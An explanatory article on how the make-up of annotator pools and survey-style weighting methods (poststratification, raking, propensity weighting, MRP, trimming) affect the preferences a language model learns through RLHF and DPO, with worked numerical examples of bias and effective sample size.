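# How the choice of stratification variables in annotator pools shapes the values a model learns

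## What are stratification variables, and how do annotators' judgements become a model's behaviour?

A stratification variable is a characteristic, such as age, education or religion, that survey organisers use to make their sample resemble a larger population. Pollsters have used them for most of a century. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, faced the same problem much later, because they too use the opinions of a limited number of people to represent those of many more.

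A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It then writes fluently, but it also reproduces what the text contained, including abuse. To turn it into a usable assistant, developers show people two or more answers to the same request and record which one they judge better. These people are called annotators, the records are preference data, and all the annotators behind one dataset form its annotator pool. If people of different ages, faiths or politics judge answers differently, the make-up of the pool can change what the model says.

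### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One candidate reply offers support based on the user's faith, and the other leaves religion out and says that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to show how two groups of users can want different things from the same system. Now suppose an annotator picks the secular reply.

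What happens next is mostly curve fitting. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a request x and two answers a and b with scores r(x, a) and r(x, b), it gives the probability that an annotator prefers a:

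P(a preferred to b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

If answers a and b have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen, and the probability of choosing a approaches one as its score rises further above b's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each recorded choice raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, and the change is larger when the current scores made that choice unlikely. If 59 of 100 annotators pick the secular reply and 41 the religious one, the best fit puts the secular reply's score ln(59/41), or about 0.36, above the religious reply's.

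The formula does not include who made the choice. The annotator's religion may well have determined the choice, but the reward model receives only the request and the answers. Anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input is called hidden context, and the reward model can only average over it.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point so that it doesn't drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by the penalty strength β, puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the language model directly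 on the annotators' choices. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found that the earlier projects used a reward model with reinforcement learning and several later ones used DPO.

Either route can magnify a modest majority, so a slight skew in the annotator pool can affect the model more than its size suggests. At the mathematical optimum, a score gap of d multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(d/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the gap of 0.36 multiplies the odds of the secular reply by about 38. A model that began by giving the two replies equally often would end up giving the religious one about once in 39 times, although 41% of annotators preferred it. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so this is a rough upper bound.

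The model's own replies also limit what any group of annotators can teach it, because nobody can prefer a reply it never wrote. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies in the usual way from each of 21 models, on average only 15% of a model's sets contained any reply that leaned towards traditional or religious values.

### What "values" means here

"The values a model learns" refers to measurable tendencies in its answers, specifically how often the model leans one way or the other on requests where reasonable people want different things. The phrase isn't a claim about what a model believes or wants. To measure such tendencies, Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared replies leaning to either side of a value dimension, coded 1 and 0, and a balanced reply, coded 0.5. A person's position on the dimension is the average code of the replies they chose. For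 models, another AI system compared their free-written answers with the balanced reply. Its judgements matched the hand-made labels 80 to 91% of the time, so scores of this kind contain some error.

Factual accuracy is a separate matter. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that annotators need knowledge or expertise to judge questions of fact, but need no special qualification to judge questions about a community's standards, provided that together they represent the community.

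A single choice can reflect both an annotator's values and their judgement of the facts. An annotator who picks the blunter of two medical answers may prefer bluntness or may have spotted an error in the other answer, but the record contains only the choice. Experiments on values are therefore easier to interpret when the competing answers are equally true.

### Population, pool, cell and quota

The target population is the people whose judgements the pool should represent. A cell is a group with one combination of values on the stratification variables, such as religious people under 45. A quota is the number of annotators the recruiter must find in a group before closing that group to new recruits.

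Suppose half of a country's adults are under 45, and 55% are religious. A developer recruits 100 annotators online with a quota on age alone: 50 under 45 and 50 aged 45 or over.

| Cell | Share of target population | Annotators in the pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45, religious | 20% | 10 |
| Under 45, not religious | 30% | 40 |
| 45 or over, religious | 35% | 25 |
| 45 or over, not religious | 15% | 25 |

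The pool matches the country on age exactly. But the recruiter set no quota on religion, and religious people signed up less often, so they make up 35% of the pool. Suppose that 80% of religious people, and 20% of everyone else, prefer the religious reply to the grieving user. Then 53% of the country prefers it but only 41% of the pool does, which gives the 59-to-41 split above. The reward model learns to favour the reply that most of the country likes less, and the age figures would not reveal this. With quotas on all four cells, 53 of the 100 annotators would have picked the religious reply, and the reward model would have scored it higher.

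An annotator pool cannot have quotas for every characteristic, because the combinations multiply too quickly. Four age bands, four levels of education, five religious groups and six regions already make 480 cells, and a pool of a few hundred people would leave most of them empty. The pool's designers therefore have to choose which variables to stratify by.

Some pools have no target population in this sense. Coyne distinguishes annotators who represent the public from annotators who extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In the second role, the best annotator is whoever best predicts the designers' judgements, so the country's age structure is irrelevant. In their course *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, the survey methodologists Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) ask what the target population for data labelling is, a question developers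 seldom answer in print.

### Where a variable can enter

Developers can first stratify the pool at recruitment. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, advise them to define the target population and then recruit to stratified quotas, as in a careful survey. Recruitment can also select for opinion, even if nobody describes it that way. Chalkidis found that some early projects screened candidates partly on how well their ratings agreed with the development team's. A pool screened this way could match the public on age and sex but still differ from it in outlook.

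After collection, developers can weight the judgements so that annotators from under-represented cells count for more, but only on characteristics the annotators were asked about. Survey researchers do this routinely, while machine-learning researchers typically don't, according to Eckman and colleagues. One reason is that a typical project collects about three judgements on each of thousands of items, and three people cannot represent a population. This is a good objection to weighting the verdict on a single item, but it seems weaker for a reward model, which is trained on all the comparisons together.

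Researchers can also use a variable during analysis, to split the judgements by group or to compare a trained model's answers with what each group prefers. This doesn't change the training, but it can reveal gaps between groups or between the model and a group. It also depends on records that link each judgement to facts about the annotator.

### Who annotates now

Some annotators come from online panels, whose members sign up to answer questions for pay. Zhang and colleagues used the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in five countries, matched to each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States on race as well. Most large-scale labelling does no such matching. Eckman and colleagues note that the usual crowdwork platforms recruit by open sign-up, and that their workers tend to be younger and better educated and to have lower incomes.

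Contracted workers supply much of the human judgement that AI companies use. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states in the September 2026 documentation for two of its models that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that outside vendors vetted them. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the labelling vendor Scale AI hosts, counts 200,000 earning opportunities in the United States in 2024 and says that "relatively little is known" about the people who take them.

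A growing share of annotators are domain experts. Mercor, a company that finds specialists in software, law and medicine for AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, as reported in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature. Many of them write detailed criteria for a good answer rather than just choosing between two. Some of the lawyers who judged legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026) earned $100 to $150 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes this better-paid workforce as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent holders of advanced degrees. This group is not representative of any country's population, and expertise in contract law is no evidence that a person's views on religion or the family are typical.

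Users are annotators too, mostly without thinking of it that way, and this pool consists of those who choose to give feedback. Lambert shows ChatGPT displaying two answers side by side for the user to pick the better one, and other products collecting a thumbs up or down. Anthropic says its training data may include user feedback, along with data that users have explicitly permitted it to use.

### What the datasets record

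Early projects sometimes described their annotators. Chalkidis found pools of 30 to 40 people, about evenly split between men and women, mostly under 35 and highly educated. For recent models, he found no such information.

Public preference datasets differ in how many annotators they use and whether they record who made each choice. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but doesn't show which annotator made which choice. Their own Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, keeps each annotator's choices separate, and includes subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in five countries. The subsets are not balanced on religion or politics, although the dataset is meant to capture differences of that kind. Xu and colleagues add that the major public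 datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several judgements into one label, which erases disagreement before anyone can trace it to a group.

Research papers report little more about their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers in language research. Only some of the tasks were about preferences. For 2022 to 2025, papers gave the annotators' age in 7.3% of tasks, their gender in 8.3% and their political orientation in 0.7%, or 14 tasks out of 1,901. The figure for education was 47%, but the extraction rules counted education as reported for any pool of experts. Researchers may have collected details they didn't publish, but outsiders can't use unpublished details to check the pool or reweight it.

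### When an AI system does the judging

In a growing share of preference data, no human annotator chooses between the answers. Instead, a developer writes down principles, and an AI judge uses them to compare answers. Chalkidis reports that model-generated data made up most of what Meta and Alibaba used in some of their recent projects, and that the latest documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic leaves it unclear whether they used any human choices. Anthropic's 2026 statement about preference selection suggests that it still does. Anthropic says this stage of training aims to make the model behave in line with the values in a written constitution. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that using AI judges moves decisions away from the people who contribute data, towards the judge and those who prompt it.

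Quotas on annotators don't affect that kind of data, so the question becomes who wrote the principles or voted on them. Chalkidis concludes that, across the six families in his audit, the development team most likely chose the objectives on the company's behalf. If a company instead puts its principles to a public vote, the voters replace the annotator pool, and someone must again decide which characteristics should match those of the public.

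## How do survey weights change what a model is trained on?

A developer can correct a skewed annotator pool by weighting it instead of recruiting a new one. Each annotator's weight is a number that sets how much their choices affect the model's scores. Survey researchers calculate weights in several ways, which differ mainly in what the researcher must know about the population.

### Calculating the weights

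Poststratification is the simplest method. It divides each cell's share of the target population by its share of the pool and assigns the result as a weight to everyone in the cell. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, religious people under 45 made up 20% of the country but 10% of the pool, so each of them gets a weight of 2. Non-religious people under 45 get 0.75, religious people aged 45 or over get 1.4, and non-religious people of that age get 0.6. The weighted pool matches the country in every cell, and support for the religious reply rises from 41% to 53%, the national figure.

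Weighting annotators by cell, or combination of characteristics, requires the joint shares, meaning each cell's share of the population. Often nobody publishes them. Statistical agencies withhold detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy, and censuses rarely record the best predictors of opinion, such as party identification, as Marbach (2026) points out in *Bounding MrP*. Even with these shares, if a cell contains only two annotators, they may get very large weights, and if it contains none, there is nobody to weight.

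Raking requires only the population share for each variable on its own. Pew Research Center, which uses raking as its standard method, describes it as a loop that adjusts the weights until the sexes are in proportion, then adjusts them for education. In Pew's description, the loop returns to sex if the education step has disturbed it, and continues until everything matches. In the pool of 100, adjusting first for religion gives religious annotators a weight of 1.57 and the others 0.69. People under 45 then have only 43% of the total weight, so the next step multiplies their weights by 1.15 and everyone else's by 0.88. This slightly disturbs the balance on religion, so the loop continues.

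After a few rounds both variables match, and religious people under 45 hold 19.3% of the total weight, compared with their true share of 20%. The difference arises because raking keeps the pool's association between age and religion, which differs a little from the country's. Many other sets of weights would match the same two shares, but raking finds the most even set, as Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020) explain in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*.

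One shortcut is to calculate a weight for each variable separately and multiply the weights together. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well language models reflect South Korean opinion and knowledge, partly used this method. People aged 60 and over made up 11.47% of the 6,174 respondents to its online survey but 19.96% of the population, which implies a weight of 1.74 on age alone. *KorNAT* calculated weights for combinations of age and gender, then multiplied these by separate weights for education, region and income.

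Multiplying the weights for each variable can overcorrect when the variables overlap. Suppose the older members of a pool are also its less educated members, and this group makes up 20% of the pool but half of the population. Each variable alone gives them a weight of 2.5 and everyone else 0.625. Multiplying the weights gives 6.25 and 0.39, so the group ends up with 80% of the total weight, whereas raking would give it the correct 50%. Age and education overlap far less than this in South Korea, so any overcorrection in KorNAT is presumably much smaller. It would also affect only the benchmark's answer key, because KorNAT doesn't train models and only scores them by the weighted share of respondents who agree with their answers.

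Propensity weighting uses individual records instead of group shares. The researcher combines the annotators' records with those of a representative sample and trains a classifier to estimate, from a person's characteristics, the probability p that a record came from the annotator pool. Each annotator's weight is (1 − p)/p. If the 100 annotators are combined with 100 representative records, the file holds 10 religious annotators under 45 and 20 such people from the representative sample. For this group, p is one third and the weight is 2, the same as in poststratification. The method is useful when there are many variables, or continuous ones such as income, and dividing people into cells would leave almost nobody in each. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, describe it as a continuous extension of poststratification.

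The drawback of this method is that it requires case-level data, a file with one row per person and every variable filled in. Pew had no such file that included both demographics and politics, so its researchers built one, which they call a synthetic population. They started from a large government survey and used a statistical model to fill in party, ideology and religion from other surveys.

All of these weights depend on an assumption that Sarig and colleagues state explicitly: among people with the same recorded characteristics, joining the pool is unrelated to how they answer. If the older people who sign up for annotation work like chatbots more than other older people do, a weight of 2.5 makes that preference count two and a half times.

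### Estimating cells instead of weighting people

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) deals with small cells by borrowing information from larger ones. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, set out the steps. The researcher records each respondent's characteristics, obtains the population count for every cell, and fits a multilevel model that predicts the answer from the characteristics. The model then gives an estimate for each cell, including cells with few respondents or none, and the researcher averages these by population count:

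population estimate = Σ (Nₖ × estimate for cell k) / Σ Nₖ

Here Nₖ is the number of people in cell k. Kennedy and Gelman explain the borrowing with test scores from several schools. A multilevel model estimates each school's average as a value between its own pupils' average and the overall average, and the estimate is pulled more strongly towards the overall average when few of the school's pupils took the test. Likewise, if a cell has three annotators and all three chose the secular reply, MRP would estimate that less than 100% of people in that cell would choose it.

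*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) applied a method closely related to MRP to preference data. Its 23,404 annotators in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous chatbots side by side and chose the better one. The statistical model gives each of 28 chatbots a baseline score plus adjustments for the annotator's age group, ethnicity and politics, and it keeps an adjustment small unless the data clearly support it. A chatbot's score for the population is its baseline plus the average of its adjustments, weighted by each group's population share. Because the adjustments are added together, the weighting needs population shares only for each variable separately, not for combinations of variables, but the model cannot represent a preference specific to, say, young Republicans.

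When opinion does depend on particular combinations of traits, missing joint shares leave a range of possible answers, which Marbach shows how to calculate. Suppose we know only that half the country is under 45 and that 55% is religious. Religious people under 45 could then make up anywhere from 5% to 50% of the population. If this group prefers the religious reply 60% of the time, older religious people prefer it 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 20% of the time, national support lies between 43% and 52%. With the true joint shares, it is 49%. In the Swiss referendums that Marbach examined closely, such ranges were narrow enough to separate regions with high support from regions with low support, so the missing figures caused only limited problems.

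| Method | What the researcher must know about the population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poststratification | Share of every combination (joint shares) | A weight for each cell |
| Raking | Share for each variable taken singly | A weight for each annotator |
| Propensity weighting | Case-level data with every variable | A weight for each annotator |
| MRP | Joint shares, unless the model only adds up separate effects | An estimate for each cell and the population |

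The other methods fit into ordinary training with little change, but MRP produces estimates instead of weights. A developer could train a reward model on the estimated population share for each pair of answers. However, a preference dataset may have only one judgement about each of many thousands of pairs, whereas Petrova and colleagues had tens of thousands of judgements about 28 chatbots.

### The weighted loss

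Training a reward model means reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the recorded choices. For a single comparison, the loss is

ℓ = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer),

where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers already weight individual comparisons for reasons unrelated to representation. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), for example, treats weighting as a way to train specialised reward models on preference data of mixed origin and quality.

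Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, attach the weights to people. If annotator i has weight wᵢ and supplied nᵢ comparisons, and ℓᵢⱼ is the loss on comparison j from that annotator, the total loss is

L = (1/W) × Σᵢ (wᵢ/nᵢ) × Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ,

where W is the sum of all the annotators' weights. The same formula works for DPO, with the DPO loss in place of ℓ. Sana and colleagues derive their weights from lotteries for citizens' panels, but weights from poststratification, raking or propensity weighting can take their place.

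### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose 80% of an annotator pool is younger and 20% is older, while the population is split evenly between the two groups. Poststratification gives younger annotators a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Every annotator judges the same two answers, A and B. Younger annotators prefer A 60% of the time and older ones 30%.

Without weights, A's share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. With weights, each age group counts for half, and A's share is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%. If s is A's share and d is A's score minus B's, the loss on this pair is

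The loss is −[s × ln P + (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)], where P is the probability of choosing A, which the Bradley-Terry formula calculates from d.

It is smallest when P equals s, so the best score difference is d = ln(s/(1 − s)).

| | Share for A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 54% | ln(54/46) = +0.16 |
| Weighted | 45% | ln(45/55) = −0.20 |

The unweighted reward model ranks A above B, and the weighted one ranks B above A, although the annotators' judgements are the same. Further training can widen the gap. If the penalty strength β is 0.1 and the language model starts out giving both answers equally often, the mathematically optimal model gives A 83% of the time after unweighted training and 12% of the time after weighted training.

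The reversal happens because opinion is nearly even. If 80% of younger annotators and 50% of older ones had preferred A, the weights would have lowered A's share from 74% to 65%, and A would still have led. So weighting should change a model's behaviour most on contested requests, and should not change which answer ranks higher when both age groups prefer the same one.

### Why divide by the number of comparisons?

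Real annotators, unlike those in the example, do different amounts of work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's early preference data, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of it, or about 4% each on average. An ordinary loss weights every comparison equally, so annotators have more influence on the model simply because they complete more comparisons.

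Unequal workloads can undo the age weights. Suppose 80 younger annotators each judge 50 pairs and 20 older ones each judge 10, with the same preferences as before on every pair. If the developer applies the age weights without adjusting for workload, younger people contribute 80 × 0.625 × 50 = 2,500 units of weight and older people 20 × 2.5 × 10 = 500. Older people then have a sixth of the influence instead of half, A's share rises to 55%, and the reward model ranks A first again. Dividing each annotator's weight by the number of comparisons they made restores the even split and A's 45% share. Sana and colleagues call this principle "one person, one voice".

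Medical statisticians face the same choice when they study teeth. People with poor dental health tend to have fewer teeth, so an average over all teeth gives them less influence, while an average over patients counts everyone equally. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* explains that the two averages can differ when the number of observations per person is related to the outcome. For annotators, the choice matters most if those who do the most work also judge differently from the rest, which seems likely when some treat annotation as a full-time job.

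OpenAI's developers made a similar correction for requests. Their annotators ranked several answers to each request, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shuffling all these comparisons together made the reward model overfit, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely. The developers kept all the comparisons from one request together and averaged their losses.

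Dividing by annotator gives someone who made one hasty choice as much weight as someone of the same age who made 500 careful ones. It also doesn't balance the age groups on any particular request, because few older annotators may have seen it. Lee and colleagues handled this in KorNAT by weighting each question separately. They multiplied each response by the size of the respondent's age-and-gender group divided by the number in that group who had answered the question.

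Training proceeds in small batches, and Sana and colleagues divide each batch's weighted loss by the total weight in the batch, which keeps the updates at a steady size. If a batch held only one comparison, this division would cancel its weight completely, so batches must be large enough to mix annotators with different weights.

### Can training wash the weights out?

A large neural network doesn't always respond to weights as the formula suggests. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with errors on one animal weighted up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data they no longer affected the share of images that the networks classified as dogs. The same happened when they trained BERT, an early language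 model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing.

Weights determine which training examples a model fits best when it cannot fit them all perfectly. When younger and older annotators disagree about the same pair, no set of scores can fit both, so the weights should keep their effect. But many preference datasets have only one judgement per pair. A large enough model could then fit every annotator's choices, so the weights would gradually stop mattering.

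The effect of weighting may seldom fade in practice, because developers avoid many passes over preference data. BERT runs with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle down, compared with the usual three or four. For longer training, discarding some comparisons from over-represented groups looks safer, since removing examples kept its effect in Byrd and Lipton's tests. Copying the judgements of under-represented annotators, as *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes, is equivalent to weighting, so its effect would probably fade too.

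### What weights cost in precision

Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people, so chance matters more. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted annotators that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 1,000 annotators in the age example, 800 have a weight of 0.625 and 200 have a weight of 2.5. The weights add up to 500 + 500 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 312.5 + 1,250 = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, or 1,000,000/1,562.5 = 640. For a share near one half, the margin of error grows from about 3.1 percentage points to 3.9.

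Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, but here they are related because older people are less likely to prefer A. An exact calculation that treats the numbers of younger and older annotators as fixed shows that the weighted estimate for this pair is as precise as one from about 733 equally weighted annotators. Kish's formula is still a useful rule of thumb, partly because it needs only the weights and so gives the same figure for every request.

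It also shows how much unequal workloads reduce a pool's effective size. If 20 of 100 annotators supply 80% of the comparisons in equal parts, and the other 80 share the rest equally, the pool is equivalent to about 31 annotators with equal workloads.

Weighting reduces precision, but the reduction in bias can be well worth it. Sarig and colleagues simulated a survey of 1,000 people in which average happiness was 48.6, compared with 56.3 in the population. Propensity weights brought the estimate to 53.4 and reduced the effective sample size to 527. The remaining error was larger than the margin of error, so a bigger sample of the same kind of people would not have removed it.

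### Trimming extreme weights

Weights in that simulation ran from 0.31 to 11.65, so the most heavily weighted person counted nearly 40 times as much as the least. In training, a weight that high would also amplify the annotator's mistakes and odd tastes. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a review of methods for selecting and weighting training data, also warns that poorly calibrated weights can destabilise training. A common remedy is trimming, which lowers any weight above a set ceiling to that ceiling.

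Trimming lowers the variance, the part of the error that comes from chance, but it usually adds bias, because the pool moves back towards its original skew. With 1,000 annotators, the age example gives these results:

| Ceiling on weights | Older people's share of total weight | Share for A | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45.0% | 640 |
| 2 | 44% | 46.7% | 728 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 48.8% | 839 |
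| 1 | 29% | 51.4% | 956 |
| No weighting | 20% | 54.0% | 1,000 |

A ceiling of 1.5 on the weights adds a bias of almost four percentage points. With 1,000 annotators, this roughly doubles the typical error, from 2.0 points to 4.1. With only 20 annotators, chance alone produces a typical error of about 14 points, and the same ceiling lowers the total to 13. At a ceiling of 1, A leads again, so the choice of ceiling can determine which answer the model learns to prefer.

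Trimming can even reduce bias when the extreme weights are mistakes. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, simulated medical studies with 500 observations each and calculated the weights with a model that wrongly ignored how characteristics combine. In the most complex scenario, capping the largest 13% of weights at a common value cut the bias in the estimated treatment effect from 30.3% to 6.5%. Trimming beyond the best level, which varied by scenario, raised the bias again. The researchers advise improving the model behind the weights before trimming. In the simulations in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, light trimming never hurt when the model behind the weights was correct, but heavier trimming sometimes added bias that outweighed its benefits in large samples.

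A developer can also prevent extreme weights by merging small groups or removing a variable from the weighting. Removing a variable does little harm if it is unrelated to how people judge the answers. Otherwise, any imbalance on that variable in the annotator pool goes uncorrected in the training data.

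## When does leaving out a variable distort the result, and by how much?

Weighting matches an annotator pool to the target population only on the variables the developer chose. The annotators still differ from that population in many other ways, but most of these differences are harmless. An omitted variable biases the result only if, among people in the same weighting cell, it is related both to joining the pool and to the judgement.

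Leaving out a variable distorts the result only if, within the cells used for weighting, the variable is related to both who joins the pool and how they judge answers. Typing speed may well affect who joins, because fast typists earn more when the work pays by the item, but a surplus of fast typists changes nothing if they judge answers the same way slow typists do. A liking for long answers affects judgements, but if people who like long answers join at the same rate as everyone else, the pool has about the right number of them. Retired people may join more often than others and judge differently, yet a pool weighted by narrow age bands may contain roughly the right share of them, even if nobody asked about retirement.

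### The size of the bias

Bethlehem (2014), in *Solving the nonresponse problem with sample matching?*, gives a formula for the bias that remains when a researcher matches a self-selected panel to the population:

bias = Σ (Nₖ/N) × Cₖ / p̄ₖ

Here Nₖ/N is cell k's share of the population, and p̄ₖ is the average probability that someone in the cell joins the pool. Cₖ is the covariance within the cell between a person's probability of joining and their judgement, coded 1 if they prefer a given answer and 0 if they don't. Cₖ is positive if people who prefer the answer are more likely to join, and zero if the two are unrelated. The bias disappears if Cₖ is zero in every cell.

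Suppose a user asks a medical question, and annotators choose between a cautious answer that sends the user to a doctor and a more direct one. Half of young people and half of old people have high trust in institutions. High-trust people are four times as likely to join the pool, so they make up 80% of it. They prefer the cautious answer 60% of the time, and low-trust people prefer it 30% of the time.

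In the population, support for the cautious answer is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%. In the pool, it is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. Weighting on age cannot correct this difference, because each age group in the pool is 80% high-trust and so shows 54% support. Any weighted average of the age groups is therefore also 54%.

The formula gives the same nine-point gap. Say 4% of high-trust people join and 1% of low-trust people do, which makes the average 2.5%. The covariance is the average of joining probability times judgement, minus the product of their averages:

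0.5 × (4% × 60% + 1% × 30%) − 2.5% × 45% = 1.35% − 1.125% = 0.225%

Dividing by 2.5% gives 0.09, or nine percentage points. When the omitted dimension splits people into two groups, there is a shortcut:

bias = (group's share of pool − its share of population) × (difference in preference between the groups)

In the trust example, the bias is 30% × 30% = 9%. Because the two factors multiply, a moderate skew combined with a moderate disagreement often doesn't matter. If the pool were 60% high-trust and the groups differed by ten points, the bias would be one point, which is less than the typical chance error with 1,000 annotators.

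The trust example has the same percentages as the earlier example about younger and older annotators, so the unweighted reward model again ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Age weights corrected the ranking there, but here the developer could apply them, confirm that the pool matches the country on age, and still train the model towards the less popular answer.

If the omitted variable overlaps with one the developer used, weighting removes part of the bias. Bethlehem simulated a population of 100,000 people, 45.9% of whom intended to vote. Older and better-educated people were more likely both to vote and to join a panel, so 57.2% of the panel intended to vote. Matching on education alone lowered the estimate to 54.8%, on age alone to 51.5%, and on both to 45.5%.

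Bethlehem also compared matching individuals, filling quotas and poststratifying. For a given set of variables, all three left practically the same bias, so the choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Bethlehem had built the population so that age and education fully explained who joined, but a developer working with a real pool cannot know that any list of variables is complete.

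### Why more annotators do not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the error of any sample average as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. The second depends on f, the fraction of the population in the sample. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how much they disagree. The identity is exact however people joined the sample. It comes from the same covariance as Bethlehem's formula, but uses who actually joined instead of each person's probability of joining.

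If the country in the trust example has a million adults and the pool has 1,000 annotators, the second factor is 31.6 and the third is 0.497. Because the second factor is so large, a correlation that most researchers would dismiss (ρ = 0.0057) is enough to produce an error of nine points.

Adding annotators does not reduce the error if they are recruited in the same way as the first 1,000. If the developer expands the pool to 4,000 this way, it will still be 80% high-trust. The second factor halves to 15.8, but ρ doubles to 0.0115, so the error is still nine points. To keep ρ at 0.0057 and so halve the error, the developer would need to recruit a different mix of people, with only 60% of the 3,000 new annotators being high-trust.

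Random selection avoids this problem because it leaves no systematic link between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. Any correlation between the two arises by chance and is typically about 1/√N in a population of N people, or 0.001 in a country of a million. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough if the cook has stirred the pot, however large it is.

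A larger pool can even mislead more, because the usual margin of error reflects only chance:

| Annotators | Estimated support, with 95% margin of error | Does the range include the true 45%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% ± 9.8 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 54% ± 3.1 | No |
| 10,000 | 54% ± 1.0 | No |

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that in a close race with f and ρ fixed, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size.

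Kish's effective sample size doesn't reflect this problem because it is calculated from the weights alone. Meng's version also counts bias. It is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same typical error. By that measure, the 1,000 annotators in the trust example are equivalent to about 30 people chosen at random, and a million annotators recruited in the same way from a larger country would be equivalent to about 31. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a Trump vote in a large survey before the 2016 US election. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found an even greater loss in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, where 250,000 weekly responses were at one point only as accurate as a random sample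 of fewer than ten.

The identity also covers weighted pools. Weights change ρ, and Kish's effective sample size replaces the number of annotators, so Bradley and colleagues can describe weighting as a trade-off between the two. In the trust example, weighting on trust would bring ρ close to zero and reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to 640, which is clearly worthwhile. Weighting on the wrong variable makes the estimate noisier without making it less biased. If younger people also made up 80% of the pool in a country split evenly by age, weighting on age would cause the same reduction in effective sample size but leave the error at nine points.

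The error is largest when ρ is 1, which means that exactly the people who prefer an answer join the pool. It then equals the second factor times σ. Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, calculates this for two kinds of survey. With a response rate of 60%, the second factor is 0.82, so a yes-or-no result could be wrong by about 41 percentage points at most. For a Dutch web survey that some 170,000 people, or 1.3% of adults, chose to complete, the factor is 8.6, which is too large to rule out an error of any size.

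Annotator pools usually contain a far smaller fraction of their population than that. Low participation makes a large error possible without making it likely. In the trust example, the bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' participation rates, so it is nine points whether those rates are 4% and 1% or 0.04% and 0.01%.

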